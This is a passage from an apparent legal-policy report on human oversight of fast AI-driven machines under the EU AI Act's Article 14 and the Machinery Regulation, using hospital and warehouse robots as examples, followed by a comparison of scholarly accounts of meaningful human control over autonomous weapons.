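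An override cannot always undo what has happened. If the arm has bruised the patient, moving it back along its path does not remove the bruise. Stopping can also cause harm, because an arm that loses power might drop the scanning head, and one that freezes in place might pin the patient. Ability (e) therefore requires a halt in a safe state.

Automation bias is a problem mainly at the level of the task. A nurse who confirms one scan a minute and has never seen a bad one will probably stop looking closely. Baum and Laux identify a further difficulty when the same person runs a process and oversees it. Confirming each scan keeps the nurse engaged, but it also makes the nurse part of the process he or she is meant to watch from outside, which may reduce critical distance. Where a hospital cannot spare a second person at the bedside, Baum and Laux suggest adding independent oversight at another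 level, such as someone who looks for patterns across many scans.

### Can an overseer do what the Act assumes?

Scholars disagree more about whether people can do what Article 14 expects of them than about its wording. Baum and Laux, who give the most favourable account, define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process consciously, and is in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks AI creates. Such a person is on the loop and need not take part in every decision. Watching without intervening can be real oversight if the person would have caught a bad output.

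This only partly supports the case against per-action review, because the definition itself places the overseer outside the decision process, and Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. They also admit it is hard to specify what counts as a "substantial" reduction in risk.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says that Article 14 requires a human who can override the system, but not one who is present. Article 14 indeed never uses the word "present". For the hospital robot, though, the distinction makes little practical difference. A nurse in the corridor cannot notice and stop an arm that is about a second away from a patient, so someone can override it only if they are in the room, or at least watching live video with a stop control at hand.

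The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, also emphasizes timing in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight of automated decisions. Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop* quotes the paper as saying that oversight during operation can matter most, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. For a command in the joint loop, a person would have only a millisecond to do so.

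Gardhouse and colleagues, the sharpest critics, say that paragraph 4 "naively" assumes that overseers can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. They are writing about AI agents, mostly software, which can work at superhuman speed. They note that an emergency shutdown only works if its designers have anticipated the events that should trigger it, and that a system can only return to a safe state if one exists. Close oversight can also cancel the benefit of an agent that works by itself.

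Some parts of the criticism apply to robots better than others. Robot arms have had stop buttons for decades, and a nurse can press one in a situation that no designer foresaw. Halting is therefore more feasible for a robot than for an agent that has already sent a thousand emails. Following the robot's behaviour in real time is harder. A person can see an arm move but not what its policy will output next, and the arm may move too fast for watching it to help. The point about cost applies in full, because an arm that moves at 8 centimetres per second does far less work than one that moves at 1 metre per second.

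If people cannot effectively oversee a system, either the system or the rule has to change. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that the Act suits autonomous agents badly and that policymakers will need to change course. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements, which leaves the provider to fix the product or keep it off the market. The text of Article 14 favours this stricter view, since it requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, with no exception for fast systems.

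### Who takes the blame

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act. It judges whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports her warning that civil servants may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions while lacking the time or understanding to influence them, which she describes as setting the human up for failure. She adds that people are poor at checking whether a machine's output is accurate and that oversight should not become an excuse to weaken other safeguards. Her examples come from public authorities, but the nurse could end up in the same position with much less time.

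*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and a badly placed overseer absorbs the blame for a failure they lacked the authority or information to prevent. The book's example is a person who reviews 300 proposals a day from an AI agent, fewer than the 480 tasks in the example robot's shift. It treats that person's approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed, and argues for fixing the earlier step where the agent formed its bad proposal. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also finds that failures are often outside the human's control, and urges lawmakers not to make that person a scapegoat.

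The wording of the Act gives little support for blaming the nurse. Article 14 covers the system's design and Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, and neither makes the individual overseer answerable for missing a danger. But the Act does not protect the nurse from other laws or from the employer. After an injury, it is easy to blame the person who stood next to the stop button and didn't press it. To judge whether that is fair, an investigator would need to know when the danger became visible and how long the stop would have taken. If the danger was visible for only half a second before the injury and the nurse needed a full second to respond, nobody in that position could have prevented it, and the fault lies with whoever chose the arm's speed and the distance.

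### Guidance and case law so far

No court appears to have interpreted Article 14, and none could yet have found a breach of it, because the duties for high-risk systems first apply in December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also reports that no known court decision has divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviewed its work. Article 22 of the GDPR already has some case law. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. But that judgment concerns whether a decision is automated, so it gives little guidance on how effective an overseer must be.

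Official guidance has so far concentrated on which systems are high-risk, the subject of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that guidance on complying with the obligations is still to come. *AI Agents Under EU Law* found no guidance on agents from the Commission's AI Office as of early 2026, and a technical standard that covers human oversight was still in draft.

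According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, if anything determines whether a human fallback works in practice before late 2027, it will be contracts. A hospital that buys the robot before then could specify how quickly the arm must stop when a nurse presses the button, and set a penalty for stopping more slowly. The manufacturer would then have a reason to measure the stopping time before the robot reaches a patient.

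## Which robots does Article 14 bind, and what governs the rest?

Article 14 binds only high-risk AI systems, and since July 2026 it no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. The hospital robot's arm is part of a medical device, so the robot will have to comply from August 2028. The warehouse robot comes under the EU's safety law for machines, which has its own rules on stop controls and supervision but no equivalent of Article 14 yet.

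### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. The AI Act lists the relevant product-safety laws in Annex I and the uses in Annex III.

To be high-risk under the product route, a system must meet two conditions, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and product law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before it goes on sale. Some product laws let manufacturers skip that body if they follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that create a presumption of conformity with the law. The amended Act keeps this option, so a high-risk classification doesn't by itself require an outside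 inspection.

The use route applies regardless of hardware. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), who apply both routes to machines and robots, name critical infrastructure, education and employment among the Annex III areas. Software that scores warehouse workers' performance can be high-risk whether it runs on a robot or an office computer. Under certain conditions, a provider can avoid the high-risk classification if the system poses no significant risk of harm, but must document that assessment before selling the system.

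The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain both routes. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also predate the July 2026 amendments.

### What changed in July 2026

High-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I must meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. For high-risk AI in products under Section B, Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's provisions, mainly on classification, real-world testing and amendments to other laws, and Article 14 is not one of them.

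*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026. AI classed as high-risk because it is machinery or a safety component of machinery keeps that classification but no longer has to meet Article 14 directly.

In return, the Commission must add AI requirements to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), through delegated acts, binding rules by which it amends parts of an existing law. These acts must reflect the "relevant" requirements for high-risk systems, a group that includes Article 14, and must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the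 acts contain. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft.

Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated act within two months, or four if either asks for more time. An act that the Commission sends them after early April 2028 could therefore miss the deadline. Article 2(2) sets no condition on the move to Section B, so Article 14 would not apply again if the act were late.

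Even a faithful copy of Article 14 would leave out the deployer's half of the present arrangement. The Commission must carry over the design requirements and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but it need not carry over Article 26, which requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent people. The manufacturer would have to build a warehouse robot that people can oversee, but the warehouse would have no duty under these rules to appoint anyone to oversee it. Member states could fill this gap, because the Machinery Regulation lets them protect workers who use machines, as long as they do not demand changes to the machines.

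### Dates and exemptions

The high-risk duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace AI Act duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses |
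| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for Annex I products, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when its duties start is exempt from the Act unless its design changes significantly after that date. Recital 39 of the amending regulation extends the exemption to whole models. If the hospital robot's manufacturer lawfully sells a single unit in July 2028, it can go on selling identical robots for years without complying with Article 14. The exemption ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include robots built for public hospitals.

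The exemption may not last long for robots that learn. A manufacturer might retrain the AI policy every few months, which changes how the arm moves but not its hardware. The Act does not define a significant design change, but retraining that makes a robot approach patients in a new way should probably count as one.

The Machinery Regulation's protection is narrower. It covers products that manufacturers placed on the market under the old rules before 20 January 2027, but has no comparable wording for later units of the same model.

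Article 2(13) also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for products that remain in Section A, if product law already gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. To use this power for the hospital robot, the Commission would have to find rules in medical device law that protect the patient at least as well as a nurse's ability to watch, override and stop the arm does. The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the hospital's duties under Article 26 would still apply. The Commission cannot use it for systems that are high-risk only because of an Annex III use.

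### Is a movement policy a safety component?

A robot's movement policy exists to get work done. Whether it is also a safety component depends on how one reads three provisions that support different answers.

Article 3(14) covers components that fulfil a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property. The July amendments limited the first group to components intended to prevent or mitigate such risks. Under Recital 7, this excludes systems intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance, and a new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used only for the "non-safety related aspects" of such purposes. Under Article 6(1b), however, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, even if its task, such as fetching boxes, seems to be automation.

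On this wording, the warehouse robot's policy is a safety component, because its failure can send the arm into a picker at 1 metre per second. The manufacturer's description of the product can also make the policy a safety component. The Act's definition of intended purpose covers sales material as well as instructions (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a company whose brochure promises that the robot steers around people will struggle to argue that its policy is unrelated to safety.

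Suppose, though, that the manufacturer adds an automatic guard, separate from the policy, that keeps the arm so slow and gentle that no command could injure anyone. A policy failure would then endanger nobody. Article 6(1b) leaves open whether regulators should judge the failure with or without the guard. Judging it with the guard fits the words "would endanger" better and rewards manufacturers for making robots harmless. It also makes the classification depend on a guard that somebody has to verify.

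The product route also requires that the product need a third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation applies its strictest assessment procedures to two relevant categories: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The Regulation ties the term "safety function" to protective measures, so a policy that only fetches boxes does not ensure one. The robot may therefore need no third-party assessment because of the policy, in which case the policy would not be high-risk even though its failure could injure someone.

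Machinery law also has its own, narrower definition of a safety component, which excludes anything the machine needs to work. The arm cannot move without its policy, so the policy would not qualify. But according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI*, the Commission's draft treats only the AI Act's definition as relevant to classification. A manufacturer therefore has to use the AI Act to decide whether its policy is a safety component, and machinery law to decide whether an independent party must check it.

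A learned vision system that detects pickers and stops the arm is an easier case. It has a safety function, so it would be high-risk if its behaviour counts as self-evolving. The Regulation does not define that phrase. It fits a network that keeps learning in the warehouse well, but may not fit one the manufacturer froze before sale. If regulators count the vision system as self-evolving, future oversight rules would, somewhat oddly, apply to a safeguard that exists because people react too slowly, and perhaps not to the policy that creates the danger.

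### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation applies to the warehouse robot whether or not its AI is high-risk. The regulation's requirements deal much more with what a machine must be unable to do than with how a person should judge its output.

Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation, the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and those records must be kept for a year. More generally, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has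 commanded it to. These duties limit what the robot's 1,000 commands a second can do without requiring anyone to read the commands.

Section 1.2.4 requires machines to have at least one emergency stop device. The control must be quick to reach and must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. It must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The section also describes emergency stops as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". In the earlier timings, an automatic sensor stop halts the arm long before a supervisor can, so an emergency stop could not replace it.

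A manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop device if it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. This is a weak reason to leave it off a fast robot arm. Even if nobody can press the button before the arm first hits someone, a colleague could still press it while the arm is pinning that person to a shelf.

Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risks require it. This requirement, not the stop rules in section 1.2.4, governs how the robot's wheeled base travels. A warehouse where pickers share the aisles can hardly be an enclosed zone, so the robot will need detection devices.

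Under section 3.2.4, an autonomous mobile machine must, where relevant, have a supervisory function through which a person receives information remotely. That information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and working area, and alert them to dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position. The machine must be unable to run when the function is inactive.

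The Regulation defines this supervision as "non permanent", so the supervisor need not watch the robot throughout the shift. The control system must carry out the safety functions by itself, even while it follows a supervisor's order. The supervisor is therefore a human on the loop, and the machine does the fast work. This role matches the abilities to monitor and stop a system in Article 14, but it is narrower than the power to override an output. A supervisor who thinks the robot has chosen the wrong box can halt it, but cannot use this function to send it to another box.

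Section 3.2.4 allows the supervisor to use the remote controls only when they can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and when its protective devices work. Read literally, this blocks the remote stop when a camera or guard has failed. Other provisions reduce the problem, since a lost connection must not create a hazard and the emergency stop must always work, but a manufacturer would do well to make the robot halt by itself when a camera or guard fails.

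The Machinery Regulation is more specific than Article 14 about human attention. Its ergonomics section calls for manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", a principle that the vigilance experiments support. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand. A job watching ten robots for eight hours would be hard to reconcile with these principles, even if the person had a stop button for each robot.

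### Seven robots compared

The table assumes that each robot contains AI and that its provider wants to sell or use it in the EU. "Directly" means through the AI Act itself.

| Robot | Main product rules | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Machinery Regulation | No, unless the AI also has an Annex III use |
| Surgical robot | Medical device law (Section A) | Yes, from 2 August 2028, if the AI is high-risk |
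| Robot in critical infrastructure | Usually the Machinery Regulation | Probably, from 2 December 2027, if the AI is a safety component in running the infrastructure |
| Police robot | None under machinery law if specially built for police | Only for Annex III uses, from 2 December 2027 |
| Delivery drone | Civil aviation law (Section B) | No |
| Car | Vehicle approval law (Section B) | No |
| Military robot | None under machinery law if specially built for the military | No, if its purpose is exclusively military |

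The AI Act does not clearly settle which rules apply when a machine's AI also has an Annex III use. For example, the AI in a robot that opens and closes valves at a waterworks may be high-risk both as a safety component of a machine and because it helps run the water supply. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to AI that is high-risk through a Section B product, and a manufacturer could argue that this limit covers the robot whatever else its AI does.

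The better reading is that Article 14 still applies through Annex III. Recital 42 of the amending regulation justifies the move by the overlap between two sets of machinery rules, and mentions only AI that is high-risk through the product route. Nothing in it suggests that lawmakers wanted to exempt AI used in water supply or staff evaluation from human oversight. The problem also does not arise when separate systems do the two jobs. If one program moves the warehouse robot's arm and another scores the pickers, Article 14 applies to the scoring program from December 2027, whichever rules govern the arm.

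The warehouse robot stays outside Article 14 even if it has Wi-Fi. Radio equipment law is in Section A, so Wi-Fi might otherwise have made Article 14 apply, but the new Article 6(1c) disregards third-party assessments that a product needs solely because of risks such as radio interference.

Some police robots may fall outside both laws' oversight requirements. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed for police purposes, whereas the AI Act has no general exclusion for the police. A patrol robot that identifies faces in a crowd has an Annex III use, so it comes under Article 14, including the two-person check where no exception applies. A purpose-built bomb-disposal robot that uses AI only to move its arm probably has no such use, so neither law would require anyone to be able to oversee it. If the police bought an ordinary industrial robot for the same job, the Machinery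 Regulation would apply.

Drones and cars were in Section B from the start. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account". It has a stronger duty for machinery, where it must ensure that the new rules reflect those requirements. The aviation amendments also set no deadline for new rules. Until the sectoral rules change, Article 14 gives a delivery drone's human supervisor no rights or tools.

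Article 2(3) excludes AI from the Act only "in so far" as a provider sells it, or anyone uses it, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army and a logistics company buy the same robot, the Act covers the company's use but not the army's. The Machinery Regulation also excludes weapons and machines specially built for the military. National and international law therefore govern the control of autonomous weapons.

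### The boundary around surgical robots

Medical device law remains in Section A, so surgical robots are the clearest case of fast machines that Article 14 still binds. That law requires a third-party assessment for most devices above the lowest risk class. However, many surgical robots only reproduce the movements of a surgeon's hands, and one that does so with fixed formulas may contain no AI system. Article 14 becomes relevant when a learned model helps guide the instruments.

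Whether Article 14 applies depends more on what the provider intends the robot to do than on where it works. The hospital robot has a scanning head and a diagnostic purpose, so it is part of a medical device. If the same arm carried clean sheets to the wards, it would normally be machinery, even though the patients around it would be just as fragile. Even if both versions had identical motors and similar policies, only the scanning robot would have to meet Article 14.

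A surgical robot can be both a medical device and a machine. It has linked moving parts and a drive, so it meets the Machinery Regulation's definition of a machine, and the Regulation's list of excluded products does not include medical devices. Article 14 probably still applies to such a robot despite machinery's move to Section B, because the robot's AI is high-risk under medical device law whether or not the robot is also a machine. If the overlap removed it from Article 14, keeping medical devices in Section A would have little effect on any device with a motor, and the power in Article 2(13) to limit duplicate duties would make little sense for such devices. The manufacturer has a little room to argue otherwise, because Article 2(2) refers to products that a Section B law covers and does not address products that a Section A law covers too.

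### The dispute over machinery

The argument for the move is that manufacturers should not have to satisfy two laws for one device. EUROGIP gives the example of an anti-collision device, which a manufacturer might have had to assess under the AI Act before assessing the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. Two sets of authorities could also have interpreted similar duties differently.

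It is unclear how much duplication there was. Recital 37 of the European Union's own amending regulation describes the AI Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it, and notes that manufacturers can already include AI checks in their existing risk and quality management. The complaint is more persuasive about paperwork and uncertainty than about the substance of human oversight, because the Machinery Regulation requires a working stop control but has no counterpart to Article 14's provision on automation bias.

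Industry groups had earlier asked for relief from the Machinery Regulation too. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four associations, representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment, wanted to postpone independent assessment of AI safety functions by at least 24 months. In *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, they argued that safety functions are built deep into a machine's architecture, so disagreement about which products need which assessment can affect the whole design. That is a fair point, given how vague the phrase "self-evolving behaviour" is. By March 2026 they had dropped their request on the AI provisions without giving reasons and kept only the one on cybersecurity.

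The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay to the Machinery Regulation. According to IBF Solutions, ETUC argued that AI with a safety function is high-risk for good reason, that an independent assessment is crucial to safe operation, and that postponing it would lead to more uncertainty and more non-compliant machines. ETUC was not addressing the move to Section B, but the move makes its argument more pressing, because the Machinery Regulation now has to provide protection that Article 14 would have provided directly.

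Civil-society critics of the move can also point to machinery law's narrower purpose. Article 14 protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, while the Commission's delegated acts will add only "health and safety requirements". The difference may matter little to a picker in the path of the arm, but it matters more if the robot's cameras track the picker all day, unless that monitoring is itself an Annex III use. Democratic control is also weaker, because Parliament and the Council negotiated the text of Article 14 but can only accept or reject the Commission's version for machines.

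For physical safety, having the Machinery Regulation in place of Article 14 could still work out reasonably well, because it names specific features, such as a bounded movement space and a stop that works in every mode, while Article 14 leaves more to the provider. Losing Article 26 may matter more to the pickers, because a robot with an excellent supervisory function can still be badly supervised if the warehouse gives the job to someone who is also packing boxes.

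## Does meaningful human control require a decision on every use of force?

Most accounts of meaningful human control require a person to decide on each attack rather than approve every shot, and one attack can include many shots at several targets. For weapons that fire at people, some accounts also require a human decision about each target. No treaty settles the question. The AI Act excludes purely military systems, so the answer depends on the general law of war, each country's own rules, and United Nations talks that ended in November 2026 without a commitment to a binding treaty.

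### The first lists of conditions

When Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, it attached three conditions, as Horowitz and Scharre recount in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for an American think tank. The people who plan an attack must have adequate information about the target area, why an object has been identified as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

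None of these conditions is about single shots, but Article 36 added that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the effects. On this view, one human decision can cover several objects, but not a series of situations that the person has not considered.

In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) called for a commander to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and a means of suspending the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have fired without a full view of the target since the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. A definition of meaningful human control that hardly any weapon in history meets cannot explain what is new about autonomous weapons.

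That reply is a good answer to the demand for full awareness but a weaker one to the demand for a way to stop an attack. A stone flies for a few seconds towards something a person chose, while an autonomous weapon may search for hours and pick the target itself.

Approving every shot would not guarantee control either. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person triggers every shot but knows nothing about the targets. Roff and Moyes start from a similar case in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They take it as broadly agreed that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and they add that pressing "fire" because a computer signals to do so does not count as control.

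### What the law of war calls an attack

If a person must decide on each attack, the number of decisions depends on how much one attack can include. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence". Shooting down a missile with a ship's gun is therefore an attack in the legal sense, even though the crew would call it defence.

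Several duties apply to each attack. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues list them in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must not launch the attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend it if the target turns out not to be military.

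Roff and Moyes infer from these duties that people must exercise judgement on each attack, because the law addresses humans and not machines. Control has to exist at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone must make a legal judgement, so a general's approval of a campaign plan is not enough. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

However, the law does not fix the size of an attack. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that it leaves open how close together the targets must be and how long the attack may last. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, give two examples of why this matters. In the first, an operator identifies a line of enemy tanks and fires a salvo of missiles, which coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Each missile in a sense selects its own target, but the operator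 has plainly decided to destroy those tanks.

In the second example, an operator marks out a "kill box" on the ground, and a British Brimstone missile searches it and hits what it finds. The operator must believe that the box contains valid targets, since the missile cannot wait for one to appear. But the operator has not chosen the target, so Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that the weapon has in effect made the decision. They call this a borderline case. An earlier Brimstone that worked only in this mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

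Longer searches make the problem worse. Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars to destroy. A radar that was in an empty field at launch may have moved next to a school by the eighth hour. If the whole flight counts as one attack, the launch decision satisfies a rule requiring one decision per attack, even though the person who made it could not have known the radar would be near a school.

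Lawyers also disagree about when an attack begins. On one view, it begins whenever the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on the weapon endangers anyone in its area who matches its target profile, the description of what it should hit.

Suppose a ship's gun fires at six missiles within ten seconds. If each target selection starts a new attack, a rule that humans must control every attack would require six decisions. If the attack starts when the gun is activated, switching it on could be the only decision needed. But if the crew then leaves it on for a week, the attack could last a week, and the information behind their decision would go out of date. Defining an attack narrowly therefore makes human control impossible at machine speed, while defining it very broadly makes that control a formality.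 Article 14 has a similar problem with the word "output".

An attack with an autonomous weapon seems better understood as starting at activation, since that is the last point at which the user necessarily makes a choice. This reading protects civilians only if the user limits how long and how widely the weapon can operate. Roff and Moyes worry that autonomy will encourage armies to stretch the word "attack" to cover what used to be a whole operation. They therefore think it is not enough to say that autonomous weapons must obey existing law, because an army could comply on paper by using the broader definition.

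### What each account demands at machine speed

Horowitz and Scharre set the least demanding conditions. They derive them from how armed forces already use weapons, including fighter pilots who fire at aircraft they can see only on a screen. They ask that:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful;
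- designers and testers make the weapon controllable, and operators have proper training.

Nothing here requires a decision about each target, or even the ability to recall a weapon after launch. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether control belongs at the level of the individual attack, the rules of engagement or the weapon's design. They also leave open the standard's purpose. Some people see it as a way to ensure that weapons comply with the existing law of war, while others see it as an extra requirement that a weapon could fail even if it complied with every other rule. The difference matters particularly for fast weapons. Better sensors could in principle reduce the need for supervision if compliance is all that matters, but greater accuracy alone would not satisfy a separate requirement for human control.

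The Dutch government also took a permissive position. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe its "wider loop" approach as one in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the strike. This could work for a fixed target that planners have already studied. It gives little protection when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity after launch, because the planners cannot know what will be near those targets.

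Roff and Moyes require more human judgement but are flexible about who or what intervenes. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the setting. Somebody must be accountable, and a human, a process or another system must be able to make a timely intervention. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to days. A person could hardly intervene within picoseconds, so this account already allows automatic guards to handle interventions that are too fast for humans, while humans keep the judgement about the attack.

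Boulanin and colleagues divide control into three kinds. Users can limit the weapon itself, for instance what types of target it can attack and where and how long it operates. They can control the environment by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene.

These controls can partly compensate for one another. A missile flying towards a ship is a military target and will remain one, so a crew can rely on limits it set beforehand. A bridge is a military target only while destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and that can change within hours, so a weapon that attacks bridges also needs someone watching the situation. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. Because people find fast systems hard to supervise, they also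 want limits on the weapon's speed, duration and area. The warehouse was able to limit speed in the same way, slowing its robot arm to 0.4 metres per second so that a supervisor could stop it in time.

Controls set before launch are a large part of this account, as they are of proposals for advance control directives, in which a commander specifies limits before the mission. But Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon are enough on their own in most combat, because the law also requires judgements about value and context. For example, sensor readings cannot establish how much civilian harm a military gain is worth.

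Amoroso and Tamburrini start from a stricter default. They want humans to be able to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, to bear criminal responsibility if the weapon commits what would be a war crime, and to make the moral decisions about life and death. For most weapons, they would therefore require a person to select the target, or at least to choose it from a list that a program suggests. States could agree on exceptions according to what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works:

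- Human approval of a target that the machine has selected could be enough if planners chose the target beforehand, or if the weapon operates somewhere without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas.
- Supervision with a veto could be enough only for weapons that defend against objects.
- Operation without further human involvement after activation would fail the standard, unless the limits on space and time were so tight that each targeting decision could reliably be traced to a person.

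This is the only one of these accounts that normally requires a decision about each target. It would limit most attacks to the speed of human thought, which Amoroso and Tamburrini count as an advantage because machines that react to one another could start or escalate a war before anyone understood what was happening. The political difficulty is that exceptions need international agreement, and states have not yet agreed even to negotiate a treaty. A government that depends on fast defensive weapons has little reason to accept a default that forbids them until other governments consent.

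In a 2018 account, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven base meaningful human control on two conditions rather than on a decision at a particular moment. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Under "tracing", the system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. A defensive gun could satisfy tracking at any speed if it reliably held fire whenever an airliner crossed its path. A gun whose operator approved every shot using a misleading display might satisfy neither condition.

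The tracking condition is hard to verify. A gun that has held fire in every test may still fail to recognise an airliner at an unusual angle. A related proposal by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has the same problem. He holds that commanders control an outcome if their order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur without the order. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that commanders must then know that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind. Commanders often won't know this in a crowded battle with fast machines on both sides.

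| Account | What a person must decide | What may happen at machine speed |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | Each attack, with time to deliberate and a way to suspend it | Very little |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Each target, unless states agree on an exception | Mainly defence against objects |
| Roff and Moyes | Each attack | Engagements within one attack, and automatic interventions |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Each attack, starting at activation | Engagements within limits on target, area and time |
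| Horowitz and Scharre | The use of the weapon, at a level they leave open | Any engagement the operator has enough information to judge lawful |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No fixed decision | Anything that meets tracking and tracing |

### The case for deciding about every target

There is also a moral argument for requiring a decision on every use of force, and it would still apply if the technology improved. When an autonomous weapon kills someone because sensor data matched a profile, nobody decided that this particular person should die. Many governments and campaigners believe this treats the victim as a data point. A soldier can also show mercy by holding fire even when the law permits a shot, whereas the weapon fires whenever the data match, unless a supervisor has the time and means to stop it.

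Deciding on the attack as a whole does not answer this objection, because the person who activates the weapon does not know whom it will kill. A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that artillery crews rarely know this either. But an artillery crew chooses where and when the shell lands, while the user of an autonomous weapon leaves those choices partly to the weapon. The comparison therefore weakens the objection most for weapons that operate in a small area for a short time.

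According to Boulanin and colleagues, a strict version of this view would require a human to reason about every use of force, and would generally rule out autonomous weapons. They suggest a possible exception for uninhabited, purely military targets such as missiles, rockets and drones, so a gun that only shoots down missiles might be acceptable even under the strict version.

### The precedent of close-in guns

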